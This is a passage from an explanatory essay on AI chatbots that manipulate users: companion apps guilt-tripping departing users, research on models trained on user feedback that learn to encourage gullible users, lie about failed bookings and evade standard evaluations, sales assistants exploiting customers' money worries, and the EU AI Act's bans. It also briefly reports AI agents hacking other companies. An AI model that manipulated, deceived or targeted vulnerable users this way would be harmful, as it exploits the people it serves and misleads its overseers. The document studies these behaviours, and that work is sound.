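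The rates also depend on which characters the researchers talked to. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they picked popular characters at random, and Character.ai advertises millions of characters written by its users. Someone who chooses to chat with a jealous character may want it to object when she leaves. The researchers classified only the replies to the goodbye, so their figures don't show whether the same characters had been just as clingy earlier in the chat.

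### What the replies did to people

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion chatbot the researchers built on the language model GPT-4. The researchers then told them to say goodbye, and Jessie replied either neutrally or with a line taken from the apps. After that, participants could press a button to leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

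All five of the manipulative lines kept people longer than the neutral one. The most effective was a hook, "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported that engagement after the goodbye rose by as much as 14-fold. That figure is for messages, and is large mainly because hardly anyone writes again after a neutral goodbye. People who saw the hook stayed less than a minute and a half longer. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the experiment can't show how the hook would affect someone who needs to leave.

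People then rated how angry, curious, guilty or interested in continuing they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why the hook worked. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after the manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that some wrote back briefly to protest. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained any of the effects. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on time and messages because people had to recall their feelings after the chat.

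The researchers had expected people to feel little guilt towards a chatbot they had known for 15 minutes. Regular users may react differently. According to the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas had earlier found that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, but this is weak evidence of how guilt might grow over a year.

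In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye to a fictional companion app and the app's reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows these ratings alongside the results from the audit and the main experiment.

| Type of reply | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time after the goodbye | Average messages after the goodbye | Wish to quit, out of 100 |
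|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Hurting the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Missing out | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

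The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies fit more than one type. People rated every manipulative line as more manipulative than the neutral one, but the hook didn't make them more eager to quit. People's answers about an imaginary app may not predict what they would do with a real one. Still, a company that looked only at time spent and cancellations would have good reason to drop the needy lines and keep the hook.

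### Which replies need a false belief

The neediest message in the experiment was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" It deceives users who believe that Jessie, the chatbot, will be lonely until they come back. But the participants knew they were talking to an AI, and many answered kindly anyway. One replied to Jessie's plea, "You have been more than enough." The researchers read 50 of the chats in which someone wrote back after this message, and 54% of those people were polite about leaving.

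Some users may have half believed that Jessie had feelings. But a user can also know that she is reading a program's output and still find it uncomfortable to leave someone who seems to be begging. Janice, similarly, could see what her father was doing and still felt guilty. On the pressure account, the plea is manipulative because it makes leaving unpleasant and has nothing to do with whether the user should go to bed. On the weakness account, it could be manipulative because it exploits her good manners. Noggle's mistake account does less to explain the case of a user who types "take care" and leaves, since a few seconds of courtesy are hardly a mistake.

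The plea may work much better on people who have looked after a companion for months. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* describes a later paper in which De Freitas treats these chatbots as something users care for as well as become attached to. But people who have experienced the tactic before may find it repellent. One participant wrote on Reddit that Jessie was like an ex-girlfriend who had threatened to kill herself if he left.

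Other lines imply that the user is being rude, without mentioning the chatbot's feelings. "You're leaving already?" suggests that she is being abrupt, and "I didn't even get an answer!" suggests that she has ignored a question. Both can work on a user who has no false beliefs about what chatbots are. People learn early that it is rude to walk away from an unanswered question, and they seem to carry the habit over to software. In the experiment, the complaint about the answer was a fixed line, so Jessie could say it without having asked anything. A user could notice this and still feel that she ought to reply.

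The hook is closer to deception. It implies that Jessie has something to say, but the researchers had written the line in advance and had no message to follow it. A user who stays to hear something important has been misled. Another user may know that the program will make something up and stay out of curiosity. In the chats that the researchers read, everyone who wrote back after the hook showed curiosity.

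The hook is hardly pressure, because a user loses very little by missing a chatbot's last remark. The weakness account fits better, since the hook plays on a general dislike of leaving things unfinished. Television cliffhangers do the same, and few viewers feel wronged by them. Unlike a cliffhanger, though, the hook responds to a particular person who has just said that she is going to bed.

The chatbots rarely ignored a user's goodbye, and doing so doesn't depend on a false belief either. A guest who keeps talking while his host stands at the open door relies on her reluctance to interrupt. But a chatbot may carry on only because it failed to recognise the farewell, and it would be odd to call that manipulation.

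De Freitas and colleagues call the last type "physical or coercive restraint". In their example, Jessie describes grabbing the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." The force is only described, and the user can end it by closing the app, with no consequences outside the chat. Some participants pointed this out, and one said "You can't stop me". It would therefore be hard to call this coercion.

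An app could come closer to coercing a devoted user if the company threatened to delete her companion unless she stayed online. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, some users reported reactions that resembled grief, so losing a companion, or having it change, can be a real loss. None of the six types of reply involves a threat of that kind of loss.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

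De Freitas and colleagues leave open why the chatbots give these replies. Developers may have asked for them, training may have favoured them because they keep users talking, or they may be an unplanned side effect. If a company instructed its chatbot to make departing users feel guilty, the company is manipulating those users and the chatbot is its tool. Jongepier and Klenk note that if manipulation requires intention and machines have none, a machine could only be a tool for manipulation.

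The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case, in which an algorithm tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases the behaviour it has been set to increase. If a companion company let a system test a hundred replies to a goodbye and keep the ones after which users stayed longest, the system would keep replies that hook users. Nobody at the company would have written those replies, and perhaps nobody would have read them.

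There is some reason to think that manipulation requires intention. Jongepier and Klenk report that Baron asks us to imagine someone who apologises for manipulating a friend but says he didn't mean to and didn't realise he was doing it. The apology sounds strange, as if he had robbed a bank by accident. But Baron doesn't think a manipulator must intend to lead anyone astray. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she says a combination of "intent and recklessness" can be enough, meaning that the manipulator aims to get someone to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it. She adds that he may not be aware of that aim.

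Manne's example of Joan shows how this is possible. Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks don't pay her enough attention. The gifts make them feel guilty, and that is plausibly their purpose, although Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Manne suggests that people can even behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. Joan might one day say, "I didn't realise it, but I suppose I was trying to make you feel bad." That sounds much less strange than the apology Baron imagines, because Joan is admitting to a motive rather than denying one.

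Baron's description fits the companion company well. The company wants people to stay, and it lets a system choose how to keep them without asking what that system might choose. Joan is a less useful model for the system itself. We suspect her of manipulation because her wish for attention explains the gifts, whereas a record of which replies kept people longest explains the hook without our having to suppose that the system wants anything. It would be different if the company told a chatbot to keep users talking and the chatbot, while working out its reply, wrote that this user seemed lonely and that guilt would probably keep her talking. It would then be hard to say that no intention was involved, even if no human had intended to use her guilt.

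Klenk's view that manipulation is negligent influence avoids these questions about hidden motives. It sets two conditions for avoiding manipulation: the method helps the target see her reasons, and the influencer would have chosen another method if it hadn't. Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A man who sulks because he is desperate to get his way may have no plan, but he still manipulates, because he doesn't care whether his sulking helps anyone understand anything.

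The system that selected the hook fails the first condition. It kept the hook because people stayed, and would have kept it whether or not they had any reason to stay. Engineers could in principle test this by giving the system some replies that tell users something they need to know, such as a reminder they had asked for, and others that only delay them. They could then see whether it ever selects the useful replies when those keep users for less time. Klenk thinks his account lends itself to causal models of this kind, and tests are easier to repeat on software than on a person.

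Klenk's account probably covers too much. Suppose the same system starts saying "Goodbye, sleep well" because that line brings more people back the next day. The line was again chosen without regard to anyone's reasons, so by Klenk's test it is manipulative. Klenk can reply that manipulation isn't always wrong, but many people would say that this isn't manipulation at all.

It is also odd to call a program careless if it couldn't have taken care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a variant on which an algorithm is manipulative when its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it from influencing people manipulatively. This seems better, because the designer could have taken more care.

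The philosopher Jessica Pepp and her colleagues are more willing to say that the system itself manipulates. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their view, manipulation in the fullest sense may require intent, but technologies can manipulate in a looser sense. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, they discuss a difficulty for any view that doesn't require intent. In their example, someone's behaviour gives Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early days of an old relationship. The desire bypasses his decision-making, as an algorithm's influence might, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and her colleagues want an account that counts the algorithm's influence as manipulation but excludes Daniel's case.

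We could get that result by asking why the influence is there. The other person doesn't behave that way because of the effect on Daniel, whereas the hook is in the app because it keeps people from leaving. This test would also separate the hook from a clingy line that a chatbot had merely picked up from romantic fiction. But it can't be the whole account, since a system could also select a clear explanation because of the effect it has. We would still have to ask whether the reply plays on a weakness or applies improper pressure.

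Sven Nyholm, another philosopher, prefers to say that such technologies exert "manipulation-like" influences. The difference between this and manipulation in a looser sense matters little to the user, who stays up late either way. It could matter more if a company had promised not to manipulate anyone and then argued that its chatbot's influence was only manipulation-like.

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, starts from the user instead, arguing that someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello's jealousy would still have been the product of manipulation if Iago had been a robot, but not if it had come from a bad dream. This explains why a user might feel manipulated without caring whether the chatbot had intentions. But we then have to say what the injustice was. If the chatbot told the user it was suffering, she was misled.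 If it said "one more thing" and added a pleasant remark, it is less obvious that anyone wronged her, unless she was entitled to have the company take her goodbye seriously.

On all of these views except the strictest, the company bears most of the responsibility, though not always for the same thing. If it wrote the guilt trips into the chatbot's instructions, it is manipulating its users in the ordinary way. If it told a system to maximise time spent and never looked at the results, it has been reckless. If its chatbot learned to be clingy from old love stories, the company may have done nothing wrong at first, but it can't claim ignorance once someone has shown it the transcripts. None of Flourish's 200 replies contained a guilt trip, which suggests that a company can avoid them.

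User-written characters make it a little harder to say who is responsible. A man who writes a possessive girlfriend character for his own amusement isn't manipulating himself. If he publishes the character and strangers chat with it, he has some responsibility for how it treats them. But he may never learn what it says to them, while the company can read the logs and decide what any character may do when a user says goodbye.

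## Chatbots that adapt to one user's weaknesses

A companion app can use the promise of "one more thing" on everybody, because most people are curious enough to wait for it. A chatbot can also keep someone talking by using a more personal weakness, such as a fear of seeming selfish, because users tell it a great deal about themselves. There is good evidence that AI systems can learn to exploit the weaknesses of particular users, and that many will do so when a company gives them something to sell. It is much less clear that this works better than saying the same thing to everyone.

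### Training on users' approval

A company can use its users' ratings to train a chatbot to give more of the replies they like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some users like harmful replies. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, over several rounds to get more approval from simulated users, with another language model producing the ratings.

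In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing. Most users were independent and rewarded sensible advice. The rest, whom the researchers called "gameable", were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It identified the gameable users from clues in their backgrounds, even when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

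The therapy chatbot didn't need to lie, because it could strengthen a desire the user already had. In a different set of conversations, the model did learn to lie, telling users that a booking had gone through when its booking tool had failed. Filtering out lies can still leave room for other kinds of manipulation. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

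Standard tests for toxic language and excessive agreement with users didn't reveal the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. This would be expected if the model misbehaves only with a few people, since a tester who sounds like an ordinary user will get good advice.

Williams and colleagues decided in advance which users would reward harmful encouragement. Their experiments show that training can find such users if they exist, but not how many real people would give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encouraged them to relapse.

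### Customers who mention their troubles

Newer models can target people's troubles without any special training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, had 15 models advise customers on behalf of fictional companies. They wrote 540 everyday choices between two options and asked each model which it would recommend. Then they told it to get customers to take the other one. In one case, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no sales goal, but when told to get the customer to take the voucher, it recommended the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

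Being short of money is a reason to take the larger sum, so this is a good example of what Mills calls a bad reason disguised as a good one. It is less clearly an example of playing on a weakness, since lacking money is a need rather than a disposition to choose badly. Other customers said they felt too anxious to think straight, and the assistants mostly offered them emotional relief if they took the company's option, which fits the weakness account better.

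To check whether the models were targeting these troubles, Jiang and colleagues paired each message with one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." They counted the replies that used the customer's situation to push her towards a choice, then subtracted any difference between the paired messages that existed without a sales goal. In the nine open models, which anyone can download and run, the sales goal raised the share of such replies by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. For customers short of money, the extra rise was 10.4 points. For the newest Gemini model in the study, the figures were 19.4 and 21.6 points.

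Twelve of the 15 models targeted distress or money trouble, but customers with nobody to talk to were at no extra risk, and those who admitted they didn't understand the subject were at slightly less risk than those who said they did. Some models behaved much better than others. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in no more than 2.1% of replies, whatever its instructions. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it fairly often but tended not to exploit money trouble, and it advised one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

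The customers were imaginary and sent only one message each, so the study couldn't measure whether they would have taken the voucher. It also didn't measure how often real companies give their assistants such instructions.

### A savings adviser that knows a user well

An assistant can use personal information to change someone's mind without exploiting a weakness. Suppose Lena uses a savings chatbot run by an investment company. She takes home $3,000 a month and wants $12,000 in two years for a deposit on a flat, and the chatbot has both figures. She has told it how much she regrets keeping her money in the bank while her friends got rich on Bitcoin, which reveals her fear of missing out. The company wants her to buy its technology fund, which could rise sharply or lose a third of its value.

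The chatbot could fit its argument to Lena's interests. If she saves $500 a month, she will have her deposit in two years even without interest, so she has little reason to take a risk. The chatbot could point this out and recommend an ordinary savings account. It might recommend the fund to someone with the same income who was saving for a retirement thirty years away.

The chatbot could also fit the argument to what Lena knows. If she has never owned a fund, it can leave out the jargon and explain that a fall of one third just before she needed the money would leave her with $8,000. She would then need another eight months to save the rest.

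Or it could fit the argument to her weakness. It might tell her, truthfully, that thousands of people her age bought the fund this month, and ask whether she wants to miss out again. Neither her age group's purchases nor her regret about Bitcoin is a good reason to risk the deposit, but they could make choosing the savings account feel like repeating her mistake. The company could even tell her that it earns more if she buys the fund, and the appeal might still work.

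The last message is manipulative because of how the chatbot uses the information. It could use the same fear to protect Lena, by reminding her that she tends to rush when her friends are making money and suggesting that she wait a week. An urgent message isn't always manipulative. If Lena has to sign up by Friday for her employer to add money to her pension, she could miss out, and the chatbot should tell her so.

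### How much personal details add

The largest of these studies of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Some of the models were given the participant's first rating and written reasons for it. Some methods of personalization also used nine further details, such as the participant's age and the party they supported.

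On average, personalisation moved people an extra 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method of personalising added more than one point. Other changes to the chatbot made a bigger difference:

| Change to the chatbot | Extra change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Using personal information | 0.43 |
| Training the model with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
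| Telling it to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing the replies that another model predicted would persuade best (open models only) | 2.32 |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | 3.50 |

When the newer GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, 62% of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it followed other instructions. Someone who worries only about personal targeting could overlook a chatbot that persuades people without targeting them, using a stream of plausible claims, many of them false.

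These results are better evidence about fitting arguments to people's opinions and knowledge than about exploiting their weaknesses. A woman's age, party and reasons for opposing a housing policy may help a model choose a relevant argument, but they reveal little about her insecurities. The small average effect also doesn't rule out large effects on a few people. If personalisation moved 2% of participants by 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found. There is no evidence that this happened.

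Other researchers have reported larger benefits from personalisation, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Francesco Salvi and colleagues studied debates with 900 participants. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human debater without that information. The comparison therefore combines the effect of personalisation with any difference between GPT-4 and human debaters. Personalisation probably explains part of the result, because GPT-4 without the information was about as persuasive as the human debaters.

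In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test, recruiting 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to ask GPT-4o for everyday advice about money, health, work, privacy or relationships. Some chatbots had a hidden goal, either harmful, such as getting users to spend more, or helpful, such as pointing out cheaper alternatives. Some also had a profile of the user's values, personality and aims in life. Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after five to ten exchanges.

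The chatbots with hidden goals moved beliefs towards those goals by 5.83 points on average, compared with 1.44 points for chatbots without hidden goals. This effect is small (a standardised difference of 0.20) and came from the harmful goals. Chatbots with a harmful goal moved beliefs by 10.38 points when they had a profile and 9.70 points when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

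The profiles did change what the chatbots said. Human raters scored the conversations with profiles an average of 3.83 out of 5 for personalisation, and those without 2.00. But the chatbots without profiles could still learn about people as they talked. Each of the two harmful groups also had only about 170 people, whose responses varied widely, so Shen and colleagues could easily have missed a real difference of three or four points.

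The profiles also mixed together the three ways of fitting an argument to a person. A model could use someone's life goals to work out what was good for her, use her answers about mood swings to find a weak spot, or just mention her hobbies. A better experiment would give people with Lena's fear the same bad recommendation from five different chatbots. The first would know nothing about them, the second would know their income and goals, the third would know what they understood about investing, and the fourth would know about their fear. The fifth would play on someone else's fear. If people resisted the fifth chatbot but gave in to the fourth when it used their own fear, we could conclude that the personal weakness made the difference.

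### Adding manipulative tactics

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether a chatbot becomes more effective when instructed to manipulate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance experiments, which resemble Lena's choice, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and later decided whether to invest a small bonus the same way.

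About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one fund. Another third talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal and was told not to deceive them. The rest talked to a chatbot that was also told to use manipulative tactics, which in these experiments included appeals to fear and guilt, social pressure and false urgency. Both chatbots did better than the cards at changing which fund people favoured and at getting them to invest the bonus, and there was no significant difference between the two chatbots. But the manipulative instructions helped strengthen the views of people who were neutral or already leaned the chatbot's way.

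Both chatbots did better than the cards, which isn't surprising because Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The comparison between the two chatbots is more informative about manipulation, and its results varied by subject. In the health experiments, the manipulative instructions made people more likely to switch to the supplement that the chatbot favoured. On public policy, the instructions made no significant difference, although 30.3% of the replies contained at least one of the tactics, compared with 8.8% without the instructions.

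People who heard appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds. These appeals may have put people off, or the chatbot may have used them mainly on people who were already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues left tactics aimed at individual weaknesses to future research. An appeal to guilt that annoys most people could still work very well on someone like Janice.

A hidden goal may account for most of a chatbot's manipulative effect. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective raised people's odds of choosing a worse option five- to eightfold. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful. According to Shen and colleagues, adding explicit psychological strategies made the advisers only slightly more effective. But a hidden goal makes it hard to separate manipulation from deception, since people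 who ask for advice usually assume the adviser is trying to help them.

### Showing users the tactics

If people give in partly because they don't notice what a chatbot is doing, pointing it out should help. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* with 488 people in the United States. All asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly trying to lead them towards a harmful belief, for example about taking financial risks. After the chatbot's third reply, 238 people saw a warning and labels on the manipulative replies. They could click to see which words were manipulative, how the tactic might affect them and what the chatbot's goal was.

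People without the labels moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 3.3 points for people with them. The standardised difference was 0.50, much larger than any effect these studies found for personalisation. The labels also lowered people's trust in the chatbot's intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7.

This supports Barnhill's view that hiding helps manipulators, but it doesn't show that people learned to recognise tactics from the labels. They also saw a warning that the chatbot might be manipulative, and the details revealed its hidden goal, so they may have stopped trusting it instead. Smith and colleagues could have tested this by putting the same warning on an honest chatbot and checking whether people also rejected its good advice.

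The labels were unusually reliable because they came from the chatbot, which had to choose its tactic before writing each reply. A company trying to manipulate its customers would be unlikely to provide such labels. When the researchers used another language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels barely matched those of human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other.

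Jiang and colleagues had more success with detectors trained on thousands of examples. Given only a sales reply, these were 79% accurate at identifying whether it exploited the customer's situation, and 83% accurate when also given the customer's message. They missed more exploitative replies when the customer had disclosed a vulnerability. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because comforting and exploitative replies share most of their words. For example, "I know money is tight" could introduce a recommendation to take the refund or one to take the voucher.

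### After the first conversation

In most of these experiments, people talked to a chatbot once. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants a month later and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on their opinions remained. The follow-up did not measure what happens if people keep talking to the chatbot.

Over a year, Lena's chatbot could try different appeals and learn which ones got her to move money. It might learn much more about her than a questionnaire would reveal, and she might trust it more. Or she might notice that it brings up Bitcoin whenever the company has something to sell, and learn to ignore it. Experiments with strangers who talk for twenty minutes can't show which is more likely.

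The studies also don't show whether she would lose her deposit. Most of them measured beliefs, and the bonuses in the Google DeepMind experiments were tiny compared with a typical person's savings. Researchers are right to keep the stakes low, since it would be wrong to exploit someone's fears for a year to see how much money she loses.

A company could collect better evidence without trying to manipulate anyone. With its customers' consent, it could turn off the chatbot's memory of past conversations for a random group, compare what the two groups bought over the following year, and later ask customers in both which purchases they regretted. The people most at risk may be a small minority, so besides comparing averages, the company would have to look separately at customers who had told the chatbot about a fear like Lena's.

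## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI and other rules

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, bans some manipulative AI systems. Article 5(1)(a) covers techniques a system might use on anyone, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting people in certain vulnerable groups. A company that breaks either rule risks a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because these are the Act's heaviest fines, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, recommend reading the bans narrowly. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they are the most detailed official explanation of the bans.

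### The ban on manipulative techniques

Point (a) applies only if a system meets several conditions. It must use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The result must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

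The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images flashed too quickly to notice, and its examples of deceptive techniques include a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice. A truthful guilt trip is neither subliminal nor deceptive, so it falls under point (a) only if it is "purposefully manipulative". The Act doesn't define that phrase. The Commission takes it to mean techniques that are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy and free choice, typically by exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances. This interpretation is close to the weakness account, but it doesn't settle which influences undermine autonomy, and philosophers disagree about that.

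Under the Commission's reading, a system can be "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission points out that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from training on human feedback. A company that makes AI companions therefore couldn't defend a hook just by showing that nobody had written it. The Commission makes an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions, which makes the rule partly about carelessness.

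The influence does not have to be hidden either. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, covers techniques that people are aware of but "are not able to control or resist". Elsewhere in the guidelines, though, the European Commission describes manipulation as covert "in most cases" and says that people being persuaded know about the attempt to influence them. A company whose chatbot openly nags its users could cite that passage in its defence.

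The condition about informed decisions is a bigger obstacle to banning open pressure. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. The mother who buys her son a phone on Monday to avoid six evenings of nagging knows all of this. If a chatbot pressured her in the same way, it would make refusing more unpleasant without impairing her ability to decide. If she held out until Thursday, she might be too worn down to act on her own judgment, and the preamble's phrase about resistance would fit her better. In this respect the law is closer to Noggle's view that manipulation requires a mistake than to the view that improper pressure is enough.

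Authorities normally have to assess how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, a test the Commission borrows from consumer law. This test works badly for personal weaknesses, since the threat that frightened Clara would not frighten the average office worker. The Commission therefore lets authorities consider the effect on a particular individual instead when the manipulation is highly personalised.

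### Significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To judge whether it is significant, the Commission looks at its severity, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Small harms can also add up to a significant one. One of the Commission's examples of psychological harm is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. A companion app that is merely more engaging because it seems human would normally be allowed.

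Another permitted example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission reasons that the health benefits of quitting outweigh the temporary discomfort. Many philosophers would say that secretly influencing people for their own good is still wrong in one respect, even if it is justified. The Commission says that the ban protects human dignity and keeps AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools". But the ban doesn't apply when a system treats someone as a tool without doing her much harm.

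The harm requirement may also exclude manipulation that costs many people a little money each. If a chatbot shamed a million adults into wasting €5 each, they would lose €5 million in total. The Commission considers the number of people affected, but it also says the effect on each individual must be significant, and a €5 loss hardly meets that standard.

### The ban on exploiting vulnerable groups

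Point (b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" and thereby distort people's behaviour in a significantly harmful way. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI toy offers children digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing the furniture. In another, an algorithm targets people in poor neighbourhoods with advertisements for predatory loans and similar products.

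Point (b) doesn't require the system to impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that people in the groups it protects are already less able to make such decisions or to protect themselves. Point (b) is therefore better suited to open pressure than point (a), but only when the target belongs to one of those groups.

The Commission interprets the social and economic category as membership of a group, such as people in extreme poverty, rather than an individual circumstance. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can count. Loneliness doesn't, because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may still fall under point (a). The airline customer who said money was extremely tight might qualify if she was deep in debt. But losing a $420 refund would probably not be a significant harm unless she needed the money for something like rent.

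### A vain investor and a nagging assistant

Suppose an AI investment assistant advises Victor, a healthy, well-off 45-year-old architect who is vain about his judgment. It tells him, truthfully, that he knows more about markets than most of its customers, and asks whether someone like him needs to spread his money like a beginner. Victor puts €200,000, most of his savings, into a single fund that pays the company a commission, and loses half of it.

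Point (b) doesn't protect Victor, since vanity isn't a matter of age, disability or social position, but point (a) might. The Commission's examples of manipulative techniques include messages tailored to someone's personal data or individual vulnerabilities, and it says that point (a) can cover weaknesses that point (b) leaves out. Victor's loss is clearly significant. It would be harder to show that the flattery impaired his judgment, because plenty of investors take foolish risks without being flattered. It would help if the company's records showed that the assistant advised equally knowledgeable customers who weren't vain to spread their risk. If the assistant had used the same flattery only to sell him a €900 watch, the ban almost certainly wouldn't apply.

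Now suppose that every evening a language-learning assistant asks Ines, a healthy adult, to buy its annual plan, and tells her that it will keep asking until she does. After two weeks she pays €120 to make it stop. Point (b) doesn't apply to her either. Under point (a), the company could reply that she knew exactly what she was buying and why the assistant kept asking. Even if an authority decided the nagging was manipulative, €120 is not a significant harm for most people.

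The case would be stronger if a companion chatbot begged Ines every night to keep talking, and after months of lost sleep she became ill. An authority would still have to show that the begging impaired her ability to decide, rather than just making it unpleasant to leave. If Ines were 12, the authority would not have to show this under point (b). The Commission lists susceptibility to pressure among children's vulnerabilities and says that a harm adults could tolerate may be unacceptable for a child.

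The AI Act therefore leaves out flattery that does a healthy adult little harm, and most open pressure that an adult sensibly gives in to. Other European laws may still forbid them. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no threshold of significant harm, and it bans persistent, unwanted sales approaches by email and other remote media. The assistant's treatment of Ines fits that description fairly well. But the directive protects consumers from businesses, so it wouldn't help if a political party's chatbot nagged her about her vote.

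The AI Act also barely covers people who use AI to manipulate their families. Its duties for users don't apply to purely personal activities, so a man who asks a chatbot to write messages that guilt-trip his sister probably doesn't break the law. The company that offers the chatbot still has to comply with the Act.

### Amendments and enforcement

The bans have applied since February 2025, but authorities could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) reviewed whether the list of banned practices needed changing. Respondents to a consultation had raised concerns about AI companions and addictive design. The Commission thought that existing law covered the worst cases and promised to monitor the rest. It acknowledged that there was little practical experience with the bans.

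The review did find a gap concerning systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Points (a) and (b) don't cover these systems because they don't manipulate the victims into doing anything. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU then added two bans on such systems to the Act and left the wording of (a) and (b) unchanged. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the new bans apply from 2 December 2026.

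The European Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities handle most others, so they would normally oversee a small companion company that builds its app on another firm's model. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March only eight of the 27 member states appeared on the Commission's list of national contact points, although the deadline had passed the previous August.

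*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies. This was the first reported test of the AI Act's enforcement, and it didn't concern manipulation. It is still uncertain how authorities will interpret "purposefully manipulative" or "significant harm" in a disputed case.

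### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

Sunstein proposes a broader definition in *Defining Manipulation* (2025). He says there is no single definition, but that much manipulation is influence that doesn't respect the victim's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Trickery and hidden influence are common examples, but the definition doesn't require either of them, or harm.

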